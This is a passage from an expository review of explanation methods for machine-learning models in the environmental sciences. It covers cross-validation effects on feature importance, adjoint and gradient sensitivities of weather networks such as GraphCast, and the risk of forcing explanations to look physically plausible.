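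In *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023) show how the choice of cross-validation folds affects an explanation. They took maize yields from LPJmL, which simulates crop growth from daily weather through processes such as photosynthesis. They trained random forests to predict these yields from 37 climate variables, using about 1.5 million combinations of place and year. They then measured permutation importance with six kinds of fold, including random ones, consecutive years, regions, and clusters of similar climates.

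The forests had an $R^2$ of 0.82 with random folds, but only 0.40 on years and regions that the researchers had kept out of the whole procedure. Sunlight in the third month before sowing ranked fifth out of 37 in importance with random folds. When the folds were climate clusters, it fell into the bottom third, and sunlight in the third month after sowing took fifth place.

The second ranking fits the simulator better, because weather before sowing can affect the crop only through the water and heat stored in the soil, while sunlight after sowing drives photosynthesis directly. When Sweet and colleagues retrained the forests without the sunlight, temperature and rainfall of the third month before sowing, predictions for the unseen years and regions improved slightly. This suggests the forests had been using those variables as a shortcut that worked only in conditions like those in the training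 data.

The first ranking could instead have come from impossible inputs, such as a season with several frost days but a minimum temperature well above freezing. To check this, the researchers made *knockoffs*, artificial values that keep the correlations between variables. They drew each knockoff from places and years with a similar climate, which preserved many of the correlations, and repeated the calculation with random folds. The ranking stayed much the same, so it appears to have accurately described what these forests used, even though it was implausible.

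The forests seemed almost identical whichever folds the researchers chose. Each was trained on about 95% of the data, and their built-in importance scores barely differed. But those scores are averages over the training data, so they could miss a difference in how a forest handles the one climate left out of its training data, which is where the climate-cluster test measures importance.

Sweet and colleagues suggest cross-validating with random folds to find out what a model relies on, and with climate clusters to study the process behind the data. Holding out whole years was not enough, because the resulting importance scores had a rank correlation of 0.99 with those from random folds. Climate varies much less from year to year than from place to place, so the random forests hardly had to extrapolate. The study covers only random forests and permutation importance, and Shapley values might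 respond differently.

### An experiment to separate the two faults

Real data have no known true attribution to check against, but a researcher could separate the explanation method's faults from the model's by calculating the same Shapley value in three ways. Suppose a network predicts 6 units more rain than normal over a river basin, and SHAP attributes the entire increase to a warm patch of ocean. If the map is divided into the patch and everything else, the calculation needs the network's output for four states. The usual method creates the two mixed states by splicing maps together.

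The researcher could instead search the records for real months when the patch was warm and the rest of the ocean was near normal, and for months when the reverse was true. Running the network on those months gives a second Shapley value. Replacing its predictions with the rain that actually fell gives a third. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Source of the rainfall figures | Neither warm | Patch only | Rest only | Both | Credit to the patch |
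|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, spliced maps | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Network, real months | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Observed rain, real months | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The drop from 6 to 4 comes from the method's use of spliced maps, since the network is the same in the first two rows. The last two rows use the same months, so the drop from 4 to 2 comes from the network, which relies on the patch more than the observed rainfall justifies. Repeating the first two rows with ten retrained networks would also show whether their results differ on real months or only on spliced maps, which the benchmark could not show.

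The main difficulty is finding enough months in which neighbouring parts of the ocean behave differently. Such months are rare, and because rainfall varies for many other reasons, each observed figure would have to be an average over many similar months. Those months might also share an unusual wind pattern, in which case the third row would show an association and not a cause.

A large set of climate simulations could supply more examples. A researcher could also use a simulator to warm the patch directly and let the atmosphere respond. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, do something similar with artificial data, removing one component cleanly and recording how the network's prediction changes. If the patch never warms without its surroundings, even in simulations, researchers cannot tell from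 the data how to divide the credit between the two, and the explanation should treat them as a single input.

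## Whether accurate models have learned the right physics

Weather forecasters can check what a network has learned more directly than most users of explanation methods can. They have equations for how the atmosphere evolves, so they can calculate how much a forecast should change when an input changes, and compare the result with the network's gradient. Networks now match or beat physics-based forecasts on many measures, but an accurate forecast doesn't show that a network responds to its inputs as the atmosphere would.

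### Tangent-linear and adjoint models

A forecasting model turns a starting state into a forecast in many steps. A *tangent-linear model* replaces each step with its slope and carries a small change in the starting state forward to the forecast. An *adjoint model* works through the same slopes in reverse, from the forecast back to the starting state.

Suppose three towns lie in a row and the wind blows from the west. Each hour, town 1 keeps its temperature, while each of the others moves halfway towards the temperature of its western neighbour:

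$$x_1' = x_1, \qquad x_2' = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2, \qquad x_3' = \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3$$

If town 1 starts 1 °C warmer, the tangent-linear model gives changes of 1, 0.5 and 0 °C in towns 1, 2 and 3 after one hour, and 1, 0.75 and 0.25 °C after two. To learn how town 3's final temperature depends on all three starting temperatures, a researcher would have to run the model once for each town, changing only that town's starting temperature.

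The adjoint needs only one run. It starts with a sensitivity of 1 at town 3 and 0 elsewhere. One hour earlier, half of town 3's temperature came from town 2 and half from town 3, so the sensitivities are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. An hour before that, they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A weather model has millions of starting values, and one adjoint run gives the sensitivity of a chosen forecast quantity to all of them.

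In general, let $M_n$ be the table of slopes for step $n$, and let $J$ be the forecast quantity of interest. The two calculations are

$$\delta\mathbf{b} = M_N \cdots M_2 M_1\, \delta\mathbf{a}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \mathbf{a}} = M_1^T M_2^T \cdots M_N^T\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial \mathbf{b}},$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the starting state, $\mathbf{b}$ is the forecast and $T$ means swapping a table's rows and columns.

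Unlike the towns' slopes, those of a real weather model depend on the current state, so the results are accurate only for small changes. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, tested this on a 24-hour forecast of a fast-growing cyclone in February 1982. The quantity of interest was the average spin of the air around the storm. Errico raised or lowered the humidity by one gram per kilogram across an area 2,000 km wide, choosing the direction at each point so that the effects added up. The adjoint's estimate of the change in spin was 17% larger than the change in a full rerun of the model.

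### A network's gradient is an adjoint sensitivity

The layers of a neural network are also a series of steps. Backpropagation, which computes a network's gradient, multiplies the layers' transposed derivatives from last to first. A gradient map of a weather network is therefore that network's adjoint sensitivity, and standard software computes it without a hand-written adjoint. In *Building tangent-linear and adjoint models for data assimilation with neural networks*, Hatfield, Chantry and colleagues examined whether networks that imitate parts of a weather model could help supply that model's linearised versions.

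Researchers can check the calculation by running it in both directions. For any change $\delta\mathbf{a}$ at the start and any weighting $\boldsymbol\lambda$ of the forecast, the two results must satisfy

$$(M\,\delta\mathbf{a}) \cdot \boldsymbol\lambda = \delta\mathbf{a} \cdot (M^T \boldsymbol\lambda).$$

In the town example, warming town 1 and looking at town 3 two hours later gives 0.25 on both sides. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) ran this check on the weather network GraphCast in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, and the two sides agreed to 15 digits.

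The gradient is exact for the network apart from rounding, and it involves no baseline, sampling or filling in of missing inputs. If it differs from the true physical sensitivity, the difference comes from the response the network has learned, not from the explanation method. The true sensitivity is hard to obtain, because a physical model's adjoint contains that model's own errors and simplifications.

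### Three references for the Lorenz-63 equations

Higgs and colleagues avoided that difficulty by using the Lorenz-63 equations, whose slopes anyone can work out exactly:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\beta z$$

They used the standard values $\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$ and $\beta = 8/3$. Differentiating gives the tangent-linear model:

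$$\frac{d\,\delta x}{dt} = \sigma(\delta y - \delta x), \qquad \frac{d\,\delta y}{dt} = (\rho - z)\,\delta x - \delta y - x\,\delta z, \qquad \frac{d\,\delta z}{dt} = y\,\delta x + x\,\delta y - \beta\,\delta z$$

The current values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ appear in these equations, so the same small change has different effects in different parts of the system.

Their network predicts the state 0.25 time units ahead in one step, while the equations need 25. Its $R^2$ on unseen data was 0.9999. Since sensitivity and attribution measure different things, Higgs and colleagues calculated a separate physical reference for each of three families of methods. Each reference uses the family's formula but takes the slopes from the equations instead of the network.

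| Physical reference | Calculation | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent-linear | slope of the forecast with respect to each input | Gradient |
| State-weighted | slope times the input's current value | Input×Gradient, LRP |
| Path-integrated | average slope on the way from a baseline, times the distance from it | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values |

At 500 sampled states, the sizes of the network's scores correlated with those of the matching reference at 0.86 to 0.99, except under the LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions. When the method and reference came from different families, the correlation was 0.19 to 0.33. Anyone who judged Integrated Gradients against an ordinary adjoint would therefore wrongly conclude that it had failed, because the two measure different things. Signs were a weaker test, since they agreed in 90–100% of cases for matching pairs and 65–76%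 for mismatched ones.

These high scores are mainly evidence about the network's slopes. Integrated Gradients and its reference apply the same formula along the same path, so they would agree perfectly if the slopes were correct everywhere on that path, even if the path itself were unrealistic.

### Accurate forecasts with unrealistic sensitivities

The network's sensitivities and attributions tended to be least realistic where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues explain this by how errors grow. Small disturbances stay small inside a lobe, so a network can respond to them wrongly and still forecast well. They grow quickly between the lobes, so a network has to get their effect roughly right there.

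Suppose the starting states in the training data differ by about 0.05. In a calm region, the true sensitivity is 0.1 but the network's is −0.1, so the forecast is wrong by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. In an unstable region, the true sensitivity is 5 and the network's is 4, so the forecast is wrong by 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. The error in the calm region is one-fifth as large, although the network's sensitivity there has the wrong sign. Because training reduces forecast errors, it does more to correct the sensitivity in the unstable region.

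To measure this, the researchers calculated the ratio of disturbance growth in the most and least sensitive directions. As this ratio rose, six of the seven methods agreed better with their matching references, and the rank correlations between ratio and mismatch ranged from −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast errors also rose with the ratio, but the correlation was only 0.23.

The scoring method may account for part of this pattern. It compared only the directions of two vectors, and an error of a given size changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. In the Lorenz equations, a high ratio usually goes with large sensitivities, because the equations shrink every small volume of states by the same factor. The same absolute error would therefore look worse inside the lobes, where sensitivities are usually smaller. A sensitivity map that points in the wrong direction still misleads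 its readers, though. If real weather networks behave in the same way, their sensitivity maps could be least reliable on calm days, when the networks' accuracy gives forecasters the least reason to doubt the maps.

### Four networks and a convecting fluid

In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied a whole field instead of three variables. They simulated a two-dimensional layer of fluid with a hot floor and a cold ceiling, in which warm plumes rise and cool ones sink. They trained four networks of different designs on the same 50 simulations, with the same training objective and optimiser, and tested them on 20 others. As a reference, they computed an adjoint from the simulations' equations, so that it described the same fluid as the networks.

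The quantity of interest was the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead. In the simulation they illustrate, the adjoint shows that this depends on a long band some distance away, along the side of a plume that later drifts into the region. They compared the networks' maps $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$ with the adjoint's map $\mathbf{g}$ using cosine similarity,

$$\frac{\hat{\mathbf{g}} \cdot \mathbf{g}}{\|\hat{\mathbf{g}}\|\,\|\mathbf{g}\|},$$

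which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. They also measured relative error, the size of the difference between the maps divided by the size of the adjoint's.

| Network | Rank for forecast accuracy | Mean cosine similarity | Mean relative error of the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
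| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% of the size of the field even after 100 steps. Their sensitivities differed much more than their forecasts did. Three of the networks had sensitivities with a relative error above 1, which is the error a map of zeros would have. The Swin Transformer, the second-best forecaster, broke the band into patches of opposite sign and matched the adjoint no better than the worst forecaster did.

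A low similarity could be harmless. In the earlier example, two models each use a different one of two neighbouring cells, which have a correlation of 0.99. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0, although the models nearly agree on every realistic map. Multiplying each gradient by the correlation matrix accounts for the cells changing together and gives (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), which have a similarity of almost 1. Applying this weighting to the fluid example would show how much of the mismatch concerns changes that could occur.

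Chen and colleagues found some evidence that the mismatch matters. They disturbed the starting state in the simulation and in each network by various finite amounts. Each network's gradient predicted that network's own response well, but those responses differed from the simulation's. The networks ranked in the same order for every size of disturbance. A forecaster who used one of the poorer networks to see how uncertainty about today's state spreads into the forecast would get the wrong answer.

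The researchers point out that the training objective rewards accurate states and affects the slopes only indirectly. The network's design probably matters too. FNO and AFNO simplify the field's Fourier components, which may blur narrow pathways, while the Swin Transformer divides the field into windows. The researchers treat these explanations as hypotheses because they did not vary one design feature at a time.

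### El Niño without an adjoint

Most climate networks have no matching adjoint. For these, Chen and colleagues propose three indirect checks and apply them to CTEFNet, which forecasts El Niño. The network takes 12 months of maps of nine variables, including sea-surface temperature and wind stress (the drag of the wind on the sea), and predicts the temperature anomaly of the central Pacific for the next 24 months. Its forecasts have useful skill up to 20 months ahead.

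The researchers averaged the network's gradients over the 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021. The pattern remained when they left out any one event, including the very strong ones of 1982, 1997 and 2015. The gradients also predicted how the forecast changed when the researchers altered sea temperature and wind together, along patterns observed during each event.

The third check was agreement with known physics. About nine months before the event, the forecast became sensitive to warmth in the eastern Pacific and to westerly winds over the tropical Pacific. This fits the *Bjerknes feedback*, in which a warmer eastern Pacific weakens the trade winds, and the weaker winds let more warm water move east. The forecast was also sensitive to cooling in the tropical North Atlantic, which earlier studies had identified as a remote influence on El Niño.

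These checks are weaker than a comparison with an adjoint. All four convection networks passed the test of predicting their own response, including the two whose sensitivities barely resembled the physics. Stability across events shows that the network responds consistently, but a network that had learned a misleading pattern could do the same. Only the third check concerns the real ocean, and it tests plausibility. Chen and colleagues likewise describe the result as consistent with established dynamics, not as direct validation.

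Gradients can accurately predict a climate model's own behaviour and still disagree with physics-based models. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025) studied cBottle, a model that generates a global atmosphere for a given sea-surface temperature map, date and time. They used its gradients to calculate how sensitive the Earth's energy balance is to warming in each part of the ocean. The gradients predicted the model's own year-to-year changes with a typical error of 0.07 watts per square metre. In the Pacific, however, the sensitivities were 10 to 100 times larger than those from physics-based climate models.

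One possible cause is that the inputs depend on each other. Sea temperature follows the seasons, so cBottle can get much of the same information from the date. Dobra and colleagues acknowledge that a gradient with respect to temperature, with the date held fixed, leaves out part of the response.

### Storm Xynthia and a poke in the jet stream

Comparisons for full-scale weather models have given mixed results. The most encouraging comparison concerns Xynthia, a storm that struck western France in February 2010. Jorge Baño-Medina led the work at CW3E, a weather research centre in California, which describes it in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025). His team asked which features of the starting state would most change the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay. They compared the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model, with the gradient of SFNO, the weather network that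 uses functions designed for a sphere.

According to Higgs and colleagues, both maps highlighted the same narrow filament of moisture inside a long plume of humid air that fed the storm. The maps for temperature and north–south wind were also very similar, although the network's were smoother. SFNO had no equations for how moisture strengthens a storm, so it must have learned the link from data.

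Tian and colleagues (*Geophysical Research Letters*, 2026) found more faults when they compared GraphCast and NeuralGCM, the hybrid with a physics-based core, with the physics-based model MPAS-A. In one test, they changed the west–east wind at a single point in the jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. A wave spread downstream in both GraphCast and MPAS-A, but how far it spread and how strong it was differed between the two. Unlike MPAS-A, GraphCast also kept a strong response at the original point, extending above and below it.

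They then ran the calculation backwards to find what determines the temperature at that point. A jet of 50 metres per second carries air more than 1,000 km in six hours, so the temperature should depend on conditions upstream, as it did in MPAS-A. GraphCast's sensitivity to temperature was confined to the point itself. Its sensitivity to wind extended upstream in a pattern similar to MPAS-A's but noisier. Its sensitivity to humidity was about ten times stronger than MPAS-A's.

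NeuralGCM did better. Its map showed clear upstream patterns but also noise at several heights, especially for temperature. Tian and colleagues think this noise comes from the learned component. That would fit the design, since the conventional core handles the large-scale flow.

These faults matter for *data assimilation*, in which forecasters combine observations with a recent forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. One common version uses an adjoint to calculate how to adjust the starting state so that the forecast fits later observations. Tian and colleagues warn that with GraphCast's adjoint, a single observation could produce noisy changes far from it, which might improve the fit to that observation but make the forecast worse elsewhere.

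### Why the comparisons disagree

The two studies used different networks, and the convection experiment shows that design alone can make a large difference. They also examined different quantities. Wind energy over a whole bay combines many grid cells, while Tian and colleagues looked at the temperature of a single cell.

Combining cells can hide a fault like GraphCast's. Suppose each of 100 cells has a false sensitivity of 1 to its own starting value and a correct sensitivity of 0.1 to the same filament upstream. In a sensitivity map for one cell, the false signal is ten times the correct one. In a map for the average of all 100 cells, each false sensitivity shrinks to 0.01, while the sensitivity to the filament stays at 0.1. The second map would look physically sound even though it came from the same network.

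A change at a single grid point is also unlike anything in the training data, since real winds vary together over many cells. The laws of motion still apply to such a change, but a network has had no examples from which to learn its effects. The result is a problem for anyone who needs the adjoint, but it is weaker evidence about how GraphCast handles an ordinary jet stream.

The physical references also differ in the processes they include. The adjoint of COAMPS includes the effects of moisture, but the adjoint of MPAS-A leaves out radiation and processes smaller than the grid, such as convection. GraphCast's gradient includes whatever the model has learned about these processes, so some of its extra sensitivity to humidity could be real. Tian and colleagues chose some of their cases to limit this problem. Most of the excess sensitivity was high in the atmosphere, where the air holds very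 little water vapour, so the training data contain only tiny variations from which to learn its effect. Chen and colleagues note that differences in resolution, variables and starting data can also make an accurate network look wrong, so they built a matched reference.

### A network trained only on observations

GraphDOP, a network from ECMWF, learns to predict future observations from past ones, such as satellite readings and weather station measurements. Its training data include no physical equations or gridded weather maps. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) examines the network's gradients with methods from data assimilation.

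They first looked at a 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, and its sensitivity to satellite measurements of the air a few kilometres up. Early in training, the sensitivities were small. By the end, the largest were west of the island, where its strong winds come from. GraphDOP's design limits how far information can travel between bands of latitude, but it doesn't favour west over east, so the network must have learned that direction.

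Another case was the remnant of Hurricane Martin, which reached Ireland on 8 November 2022. In the one-day forecast, the predicted surface pressure over Ireland was most sensitive to humidity readings just to the west, where the storm was when the forecast was made. In the two- and three-day forecasts, the most sensitive area was further west, around the low-pressure systems present at the time.

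Laloyaux and colleagues also estimated how much each observation reduced the forecast error, using a diagnostic that weather centres have applied to physics-based models for decades. If $e$ is the forecast error, $\mathbf{x}$ the new observations and $\mathbf{x}'$ the values that the previous forecast predicted for them, the impact of observation $i$ is

$$(x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac12\left[\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}(\mathbf{x}') + \frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}(\mathbf{x})\right].$$

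This is Integrated Gradients with the gradients averaged over only the two ends of the path, so the diagnostic avoids the states in between. It also avoids an unrealistic baseline by using the previous forecast, which is close to the actual weather.

Most types of observation reduced the error, but two satellite channels increased it. Both channels mix signals from the surface and the atmosphere, which may make them hard to interpret. Pressure readings from remote oceans had more impact than those from Europe and the United States, where stations are plentiful. Physics-based systems show the same pattern.

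The study had no physical adjoint to compare with, so its results show that GraphDOP's sensitivities are in plausible places but not whether they are the right size. Tian and colleagues found that a humidity pattern in GraphCast can reach a plausible distance upstream and still be ten times too strong. Laloyaux and colleagues say their explanation of how GraphDOP tracks storms is speculative.

### Correcting the start of a forecast

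*Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) also uses GraphCast's gradient to investigate why past forecasts failed. The method traces a past forecast's error back to the starting state, adjusts that state slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The method requires knowing what the weather turned out to be, so it cannot improve a live forecast, but it might reveal errors in the records from which forecasts start.

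Across 732 starting times, the corrections cut GraphCast's ten-day error by an average of 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for about 30 days. In Pangu-Weather, another forecasting network, the average improvement peaked at 21%, on day 4. If the corrected states were closer to the real atmosphere, they should have helped other models nearly as much as GraphCast, so much of each correction had apparently compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

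Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model. For 36 dates in 2017, they made small corrections to GraphCast's weights without changing the starting state. Over ten days, this reduced the forecast loss, the quantity that training minimises, by 76%, compared with 79% from correcting the starting state and 80% from correcting both. Changing the balance between the two kinds of correction made little difference to the total improvement, so they could not tell from its size whether the starting state or the model was at fault.

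They then used Pangu-Weather to check changes to the starting state, accepting a change only if it improved the forecasts of both networks. Otherwise, the procedure could change only GraphCast's weights. The figures below are average reductions over ten days in the error of the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, a standard pressure-related field.

| Corrections applied | Without the referee | With the referee |
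|---|---|---|
| Starting state, in GraphCast | 79% | 31% |
| Starting state, in Pangu-Weather | 14% | 21% |
| Starting state and weights, in GraphCast | not applicable | 75% |

With the referee, the corrections to the starting state became less effective in GraphCast and more effective in Pangu-Weather. This would be expected if the corrections now reflected the atmosphere more and depended less on one network. Most of GraphCast's improvement then came from changes to its weights.

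Without the matching starting state, the weight corrections improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse by the fifth. Vonich and Hakim suspect that the corrections may partly fit the details of each case. Pangu-Weather is an imperfect check, because any error that the two networks share can still pass into the starting state. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used for verification, also has biases. Vonich and Hakim now doubt their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result, that the atmosphere itself may be predictable for that long.

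Physics-based models have the same ambiguity. Errico warned in 1997 that when a data assimilation system treats its model as perfect, it adjusts the starting state to compensate for the model's errors. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2005 study by Isaksen and colleagues in which adjoint-based corrections reduced later forecast errors but often made the first 12 hours worse. The corrections also varied greatly with how the researchers measured the error. A correction map from GraphCast therefore shows where a change would have improved GraphCast's forecast. A researcher needs confirmation from other models and from independent observations before treating it as a map of errors in the weather record.

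### Problems with no adjoint

Even a good adjoint describes only small changes around one state. Glossary of Meteorology's *Tangent linear approximation* puts the useful range at two to three days for large weather systems outside the tropics, in models without moisture. After that, disturbances usually grow too large for a linear approximation. Heavy rain and other processes that switch on suddenly shorten the range further. Attributions are even harder to check. Higgs and colleagues could calculate physical references for them because the Lorenz system is tiny and its equations are exact.

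Most environmental models can't be tested in this way. Tree-based models have a gradient of zero almost everywhere because their output changes only in jumps. A researcher can still change an input by a finite amount and compare the model's response with a simulator's. For example, they could run a crop model such as LPJmL twice, adding 10 mm of rain in June the second time, and check whether the tree-based model's predicted yield changes by a similar amount with the same extra rain. The simulator has its own errors, though, and each comparison covers only the change tested. For a network that labels satellite images as orchard or pasture, there are no governing equations for calculating how much a brighter pixel should change the answer.

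## Whether an explanation should be made to agree with physics

Most environmental models have no adjoint to check an explanation against, so researchers often judge the explanation by whether it makes physical sense. Building that requirement into the explanation method hides the fault when a model has learned something unphysical. The requirement should also be unnecessary when the model has learned the right physics, because a faithful explanation should then agree with physics without being forced.

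### A flood model that gets rain backwards

Suppose a model calculates a flood-risk score from the day's rainfall $r$ in millimetres and the river level $h$ in metres:

$$f = 30 - 0.5\,(r - 20) + 20\,(h - 1)$$

The minus sign before the rainfall term is a mistake. It arose because many of the training sites were on hillsides, which get more rain than the valleys but seldom flood. An average day, with 20 mm of rain and a river level of 1 m, scores 30. Today, with 60 mm of rain and a river level of 3 m, scores 50. Compared with the average day, rain contributes −20 and the river +40.

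An engineer who sees −20 for heavy rain will suspect the model. But if the explanation method forbids negative credit for heavy rain, it might assign 0 to rain and +20 to the river, which still add up to the right total. Because that looks reasonable, the engineer may not notice that the model's score will drop from 50 to 30 if another 40 mm falls before the river responds.

With the sign corrected, today's score is 90. Rain contributes +20 and the river +40, so the rule about rain leaves the explanation unchanged. The rule alters this explanation only when the model is wrong, which is when the engineer most needs to see the original. A similar rule would have hidden the falling SHAP curve that exposed the Christchurch model's error about shaking.

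The rule can also make a correct explanation wrong. In the corrected model, today's 60 mm of rain should contribute −10 compared with a day with 80 mm, because less rain fell today.

### Choices that the data leave open

The best reply to the dilemma is that a model may have several faithful explanations. The two cattle models got opposite Shapley rankings only because they scored one impossible mixture differently, so a researcher who uses physics to exclude such mixtures hides nothing about how the model handles real weather.

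Physics can also guide the choice of baseline. A hydrologist's choice to compare today with a dry day or a typical wet one is better justified than a software default.

Restricting the inputs to realistic ones does not necessarily hide the flood model's fault. Heavy rain occurs with a low river at the start of a storm, and a high river occurs with little rain during snowmelt. A method that uses real examples of both will still assign −20 to rain.

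Conditional Shapley values, however, can hide it. Suppose the river averages 2.5 m on days with 60 mm of rain, and rainfall averages 50 mm on days when the river is at 3 m. The faulty model's average score is then 40 when only the rain is known and 55 when only the river is known, so the credit for rain is

$$\phi_{\text{rain}} = \tfrac12\big[(40 - 30) + (50 - 55)\big] = 2.5.$$

Rain gets positive credit because heavy rain makes a high river level likely, and the model responds strongly to river level. The credit correctly describes the information that rain carries, but an engineer using it to check the model's response to rain would miss the error.

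Two of the three meanings of "physically consistent" avoid the dilemma. Using realistic inputs is legitimate if the researcher also checks how the model responds to each input separately. Requiring the model to obey physical laws is also legitimate because it changes the predictions themselves, and the explanation then describes the changed model. The third meaning, agreement with known processes, does not work as a rule for producing explanations, but researchers can use it to check finished ones if they also report those that fail.

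The dilemma returns if a researcher makes these choices after seeing the results. If five independent methods each have a 20% chance of highlighting the expected region by luck, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%.

O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues in which 84% of the machine-learning practitioners interviewed encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of the study's online responses about resolving such conflicts, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method or result, or didn't know what to do. A physical reason for choosing a baseline is more convincing if the researcher gives it before seeing the maps.

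### Plausibility as evidence

The more often faulty models produce plausible maps, the less a plausible map should raise confidence in a model. Suppose half of all models are sound, and sound models produce plausible maps 90% of the time. If faulty models do so only 10% of the time, a plausible map raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to 90%. If faulty models do so 60% of the time, a plausible map raises that probability only to 60%, and an implausible map is more informative because it lowers the probability to 20%.

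Faulty models may often pass this check, because experts can find physical reasons for many different patterns. *Making the Black Box More Transparent* (McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues, 2019) compared models that distinguish rain, freezing rain, snow and ice pellets. Two of them, a random forest and a support vector machine, performed about equally well, but their top-ranked variables were mostly different. The researchers had already removed strongly correlated variables, so correlation does not easily explain the difference.

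McGovern and colleagues urge caution before drawing physical conclusions from such rankings. They say robust hypothesis testing is necessary to conclude that machine learning has either discovered something new or confirmed existing knowledge. By that standard, a map that matches the textbook needs testing as much as a surprising one.

McGovern and colleagues trained a network to predict from radar images and weather data whether a storm would produce a tornado within an hour. For the storms it predicted best, the gradient showed that stronger radar echoes behind the storm would lower the predicted probability. They suggest that tornadoes are more likely when a storm is isolated and the sinking air at its rear is not too cold. Both ideas are familiar to meteorologists, but the gradient map alone cannot show whether the network learned either of them. The researchers did rule out simple edge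 detection as the source of the pattern, because an untrained edge detector produced markedly different maps.

Some interpretations are hard to test. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed the use of saliency maps for programs that learn by trial and error, including ones that play video games. One interpretation in the survey was that a program had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. It is unclear what experiment could refute this. According to the survey, researchers' expectations also strongly bias how they read such maps.

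Explanations can weaken a viewer's assumptions. In the image-classification experiments of *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), participants tended to assume that the AI was right about images they found easy themselves. Saliency maps made them more willing to consider that the AI might be wrong. They became better at predicting its answers when it was wrong and worse when it was right. However, predicting a classifier's answers is a different task from looking for support for a scientific theory.

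### A surprising map of the Earth's energy balance

A rule that explanations must match expectations would also suppress discoveries. In the diabetes study that Oh uses as his main example, the best network relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures rather than the beta cells that traditional accounts of the disease emphasise. Oh accepts that people may read what they want into an explanation, but he argues that human experts have the same bias and that explanations should be tested rather than abandoned.

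Climate science offers a similar case. Climate scientists often describe the Earth's energy imbalance $N$ with the equation

$$N = F + \lambda\,\Delta T,$$

where $F$ is the effect of outside influences such as greenhouse gases and $\Delta T$ is the change in global mean temperature. The feedback parameter $\lambda$ is negative because a warmer Earth loses more energy to space. If $\lambda$ is −2 watts per square metre per degree, a warming of 1 °C increases the loss by 2 watts per square metre.

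The equation leaves out where the warming occurs. Warming in the western tropical Pacific tends to increase low cloud over the eastern Pacific, which reflects more sunlight. Warming in the eastern Pacific reduces that cloud. For example, two regions of equal size might change the global energy balance by −3 and +1 units per degree of local warming. If both warm by 1 °C, the total change is −2. If only one warms, by 2 °C, the total is −6 for the first region or +2 for the second. The equation gives the same answer in all three cases because the average warming is the same. Climate scientists call this dependence on geography the *pattern effect*.

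In *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained on Internal Variability Predict Forced Response*, Rugenstein, Van Loon and Barnes (2025) trained networks to predict a year's global radiation balance from that year's map of near-surface temperature. The training data came from climate models and contained only natural variability. The networks still predicted radiation under strong climate change, and they outperformed a linear regression designed to limit overfitting.

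Explanation methods showed that the networks' skill came from physically meaningful regions, but at much smaller spatial scales than scientists had assumed. Researchers already knew that a single $\lambda$ was too simple, but the small scale surprised them. An explanation method that forced the map to show broad, smooth regions would have hidden this finding. However, a patchy map could also be an artefact, because a network can divide its reliance among neighbouring cells almost arbitrarily.

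### Telling a discovery from an artefact

In a follow-up study, *Recent Weakening of the Global Radiative Feedback*, Van Loon, Rugenstein and colleagues (2026) found that the SHAP maps were noisy but the large-scale patterns held across network designs and training data. Retraining therefore supports the broad regions more than the fine detail.

Other methods produce maps that differ in many regions. *Quantifying the radiative response to surface temperature variability* (2025) compared a network of this kind with several regressions and other methods, using a single climate model. Most were trained on about 1,000 simulated years. On 100 unseen years, the methods explained between 50% and 80% of the variance in radiation, and the network was among the best. Most of the maps agreed that warming in the western Pacific increases the Earth's energy loss. Elsewhere, they often disagreed even about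 the sign of the effect.

The maps' appearance was a poor guide to how well they predicted. Ordinary regression produced a mostly noisy map but explained 76% of the variance, while the two methods with the clearest physical-looking regions predicted worst. One of those two maps comes from direct experiments with the climate model. Its low score does not make it wrong, because it measures the response to sustained warming, whereas the test used natural year-to-year changes. Specialists therefore have no agreed map to judge a new one against, even within one climate model.

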